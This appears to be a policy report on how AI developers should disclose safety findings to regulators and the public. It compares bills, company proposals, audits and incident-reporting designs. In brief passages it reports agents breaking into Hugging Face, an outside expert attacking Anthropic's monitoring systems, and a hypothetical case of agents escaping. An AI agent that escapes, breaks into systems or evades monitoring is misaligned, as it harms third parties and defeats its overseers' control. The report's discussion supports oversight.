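Outside experts may notice things that the company and the regulator both missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Rein needed access to do this, and a press release would not have helped. The argument therefore supports giving experts access more clearly than it supports publishing findings. But publication also reaches experts nobody thought to invite, including critics whom a company would never choose.

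People exposed to a risk also seem to have a right to know about it. Knowing is most useful when they can act on a warning, which the likely victims of an engineered pandemic can't. Still, a company that exposes people to a serious danger for its own benefit arguably owes them honesty about it, just as a doctor owes a patient an honest diagnosis even when there is no treatment. That requires telling people that the danger exists and roughly how large it is, but not how to cause it.

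The demand for democratic control is harder to meet through confidential disclosure. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes and not be left to any one company. Voters can't have much say over that pace without knowing roughly what unreleased models can do. A defender of confidentiality could reply that elected officials already receive secrets on the public's behalf, for instance about spy agencies. But voters also have to judge how well those officials are handling AI, which is difficult without any of the facts.

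### Where the proposals conflict

There is broad agreement on developers' basic duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state bills, international codes and company proposals as of June 2026. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, and assess and reduce their models' risks. The strictest proposals failed, and the laws that passed mostly resemble what leading companies were already doing.

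John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie group has a similar view. Acting early may lock in bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to make this choice easier by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and the government checks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) introduced this approach as "trust but verify". So far, California has relied on companies' disclosures much more than it has checked them. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the state needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

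The biggest dispute is over what should trigger a report. The Frontier Model Forum wants precise definitions tied to concrete harms, written with help from the companies that will have to report. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of the information most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. That would include surprising behavior, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security, even if nobody was hurt. They would keep the basic report short so that it can cover many events, and save longer reports for a few. An agency could also stop requiring reports on a type of event once people understand it well.

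The Forum's best reply is that companies would interpret a word like "surprising" differently, so nobody could compare their reports. Arnold and Llerena would address this by letting an agency write more specific rules and revise them. I think their argument is stronger, because lawmakers can't list in advance the events that will surprise them.

A bad definition can weaken even a broad law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian breach. The institute thinks uncertainty about the duty's scope may be partly to blame.

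The two sides disagree less about deadlines than they appear to. The Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause. Arnold and Llerena would require only a simple notice when a full report would interfere with the emergency response, and the details after the emergency is over.

They disagree more about who should find out what went wrong. The Forum describes incident response as mainly the job of the developer's own technical, legal and security teams. GovAI recommends:

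- Independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Rules on which data developers must preserve.
- More reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
- Plans to fix each failure, with checks that the developer has carried them out.

Each of these would have helped after the Hugging Face attack. Unlike the outside reviewers, an investigator with legal authority wouldn't have needed OpenAI to agree to the questions. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have similar powers because officials often can't know which details they need until after something has happened. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) goes further and calls for independent reviewers inside the companies right away.

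Most of the proposals would do much more to inform governments than to inform the public. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that developers publish their frameworks but file other material confidentially, including quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research. The public would get an annual report with combined figures. Arnold and Llerena want governments to share more of what they learn. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict officials from sharing information about internal models, since the federal government is usually better placed to act on a national security risk. They would also let governments warn the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate.

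Some of this sharing might not need a new law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries' regulators under an agreement, so American officials could learn about an American company from the Commission.

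Kolt and colleagues propose a different way to get companies to cooperate. Only developers that contribute safety information would receive any from the others. Developers might also pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith. This is clever, but a company that is confident in its own research may not want its competitors' findings enough to share its own.

### What the developers want

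Under a federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, developers would publish their frameworks and transparency reports with redactions, and hire an independent auditor every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would eventually evaluate the most capable ones before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out that the proposal came the day after the White House's executive order on AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders.

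CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release without penalty. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. The public would help enforce CAISI's recommendations, because the main pressure on a company that ignored them would come from customers, journalists and politicians who read about it.

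OpenAI also proposed mandatory reports of critical safety incidents, but only for "deployed models". Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face six weeks later ran on an unreleased research model, so the rule might not have covered the incident that best shows why such rules are needed. OpenAI does want outside assessors to examine powerful internal models periodically and give their findings to CAISI, but the proposal doesn't guarantee that the public would see those findings.

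OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability and wants companies to remain accountable for severe harms. This need not conflict with GovAI's idea of piloting safe harbors for early, candid reports, because those could be much narrower.

Google is more cautious. It promises to tell governments about serious risks, but says that the information "may include" test results and plans for reducing the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives this vague promise only half marks. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has said that industry standards "aren't enough on their own", according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

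Developers also have a commercial reason to support a federal law. OpenAI's version would override state laws on the same risks, and one national rule is cheaper to follow than several. But a weak federal rule that replaced the state laws could leave the public with less disclosure than it gets now.

### Bills in Washington and Sacramento

Congress has considered federal incident reporting for years. ITIF's *Pass the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) supported a bill to standardize how the government tracks AI incidents and vulnerabilities. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub where a lab could report a dangerous new capability it found in its model.

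Two newer proposals would combine disclosure rules with limits on state law:

- The Great American AI Act is a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes it as more than 250 pages long, with transparency requirements among many other provisions. It would block state and local laws on AI model development for three years. In early December 2026 nobody had formally introduced it.
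- The FRONTIER Act would cover transparency, audits and incident reporting, and would override state laws on those three subjects. It has not become law.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, points out that if a court struck down the Act's federal transparency rules on free-speech grounds, the part blocking state laws would survive. Developers could then have no duty to publish under either federal or state law. One sentence tying the two parts together would fix this drafting problem.

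A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions, whether or not it tells anyone about them. American negligence law already imposes this duty in many situations, and following industry custom isn't always enough to meet it. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court still found a breach because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, a court might expect a developer to run an inexpensive safety test that its competitors skip.

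In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers in federal court for careless design or inadequate warnings. Congress hasn't passed it. A federal duty of care would give developers a stronger reason to fix the safety problems they find, but the public might not hear about those problems until somebody sued.

The prospects for any of these are uncertain. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), who writes for the Cato Institute, sees an appetite for heavy regulation among the new members, but points out that a bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Londono hopes this will produce a modest law, though it could also produce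 none. Baird considers Congress unprepared and wants a bipartisan commission like the one that followed the September 11 attacks.

California may move sooner. On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, which would require developers to assess and address severe dangers before using a model internally, not just before releasing it. The state would assign independent evaluators, and Cal OES could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. That would make confidential reports to Cal OES much more valuable.

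A second bill, from State Senator Josh Becker, would make developers publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers. Outsiders could then see whether the share going to safety matched a company's promises. But Charnock and colleagues worry that publishing these figures could intensify the race. They would have developers publish only high-level or normalized summaries and give sensitive details to regulators. Becker's bill might fit that approach if its categories stay broad. Newsweek reports that the Great American AI Act could conflict with some of California's proposals if Congress adopted it as written.

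### Designs between secrecy and publication

The simplest compromise is to delay publication. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators at once whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, and telling the public a little later. A delay suits software flaws and business plans, which become less sensitive with time, but not instructions for making a pathogen, which will be just as dangerous in five years. The law should also set the publication date, or the company can keep postponing it.

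Another option is to publish a summary and give the regulator everything. For internal models, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers tell the public in general terms what the models do, such as writing code or generating training data, and tell regulators or trusted outsiders which parts of the training process the models work on and how much autonomy they have. The EU already works roughly like this. The weakness of this approach is that the company writes the summary. A regulator with the full document could, with little extra work, compare the two and say publicly if the summary was misleading.

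Audits let an outsider see the evidence and publish a verdict. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison is useful but makes AI auditing sound more mature than it is, because accountants have had much longer to agree on what honest accounts look like. It also raises the problem of auditors who depend on their clients for work. ARI would address this by eventually having the government assign a verifier for each type of risk. Audit requirements have been hard to pass into law, though. CSIS reports that New York's lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition. A Michigan bill still includes one but isn't close to passing.

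It is also possible to publish the fact of a finding without the detail. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a procedure for withholding dangerous research. A committee records:

- Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
- How plausible the misuse is, and how much harm it would do.
- Whether redaction or controlled access would be enough.
- How much of it the committee will release, and to whom.
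- When it will reconsider.

A public log shows what kind of material the committee withheld, who signed the decision and when it will come up for review. Outsiders can then argue that a restriction is too broad or that the committee isn't independent enough. SB 53 requires developers to describe their redactions, but not to set a review date. That requirement would be easy to add, and it would stop material from staying secret permanently for a temporary reason.

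Researchers sometimes need more than a log entry. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models give out dangerous biomedical information, keeps its riskiest prompts and answers out of public repositories. Researchers may apply for access by explaining why they want the data and how they will protect it, and may receive only the part they need. This works for a modest number of academics but would be a poor way to inform millions of users.

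*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes that the level of detail in an incident report depend on whether it is for the public, for researchers reproducing the event or for a court. Reports would mostly use standard categories instead of a written account, and each category would be broad enough to contain several reports. This protects privacy, but readers are most likely to find something unexpected in a written account.

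### Five findings, two views

These designs can be combined in different ways. The table compares two views, with illustrative deadlines. On the regulator-first view, the developer tells officials about the finding in confidence, and the public hears what officials or the company think it needs to know. On the public-by-default view, the developer must publish the finding, except for particular details it can justify withholding.

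| Finding | View | Who hears first | What the public hears | When the public hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives recipe-like help with a pathogen | Regulator first | Regulator, within days, in full | The model reached a danger threshold | At release, if there is one |
| | Public by default | The same | What kind of help it gives and what safeguards exist, but no pathogen or method | Within a month, released or not |
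| A jailbreak that nobody has fixed | Regulator first | Developers that can fix it, at once, in full; regulator if it is serious | Perhaps a line in the next system card | After the fix |
| | Public by default | The same | Which model and what the flaw allowed, but not how to use it | After the fix, or after 90 days at the latest |
| A near miss in internal testing | Regulator first | Anyone affected, at once; regulator, in a quarterly report | Totals without company names | Once a year |
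| | Public by default | Anyone affected, at once; regulator, within days | A named account of the cause and the fix | Within weeks |
| Evidence that a chatbot harms users' mental health | Regulator first | Regulator, within weeks, with the full study | A warning | After the regulator's review |
| | Public by default | Users and regulator together | The results and methods, without users' personal details | Once the evidence is credible |
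| A large capability jump in an unreleased model | Regulator first | Regulator and security agencies, within days, with test scores | Nothing | At release |
| | Public by default | The same | The rough size of the jump and how the company uses the model, but no training methods | After a month |

Under both views, nobody should publish the recipe from the pathogen result. The views differ over a model that is never released to the public. Announcing that the model exists could alert thieves to it, so the company should secure it first. After that, I can't see how a reader could use the general finding to make things worse.

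It is also fairly easy to decide how to disclose a jailbreak. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish, which encourages the company to hurry. If a jailbreak has no quick fix, the method should stay secret after the deadline, but customers still ought to know that the safeguard is unreliable.

Near misses vary too much for either view to suit all of them. A yearly total is enough for incidents such as an agent trying and failing to open a blocked website. If hundreds of agents escaped and nearly broke into another company, outsiders would need to know which developer's agents they were before they could judge whether that developer had fixed the problem. Publishing names might discourage some reports, but anonymity would be hard to keep anyway. GovAI's independent investigations would help most here, because the developer's account would no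 longer be the only one.

The case for telling the public is strongest when a finding concerns harm to users' mental health. Such a finding is of almost no use to an attacker, and users can protect themselves the same day by stopping or changing how they use the product. Users may also notice the harm before the company does, which is a reason to collect reports from users and victims as well as companies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that do this. Early results can be wrong, and a false alarm could scare people away from a chatbot that was helping them, but the developer can explain how uncertain the evidence is. If the harm might be severe, making users wait for an official review would be hard to justify.

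The capability jump is the hardest case. Unlike the public, officials could use a confidential warning to prepare defenses, for example by getting important software patched before a model with new hacking skills becomes available. Publishing might also push competitors to go faster. But voters can't influence how companies use their most powerful models if they only hear about them at release, and some models are never released.

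Some evidence suggests that earlier publication is practical. Charnock and colleagues note that before releasing Mythos, Anthropic published detailed test results showing a significant leap in the model's hacking ability. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly now have even stronger models, which the public knows about mainly from anonymous employees. A short official summary, published after regulators had time to respond, would be better evidence and would give competitors little help in copying the models.
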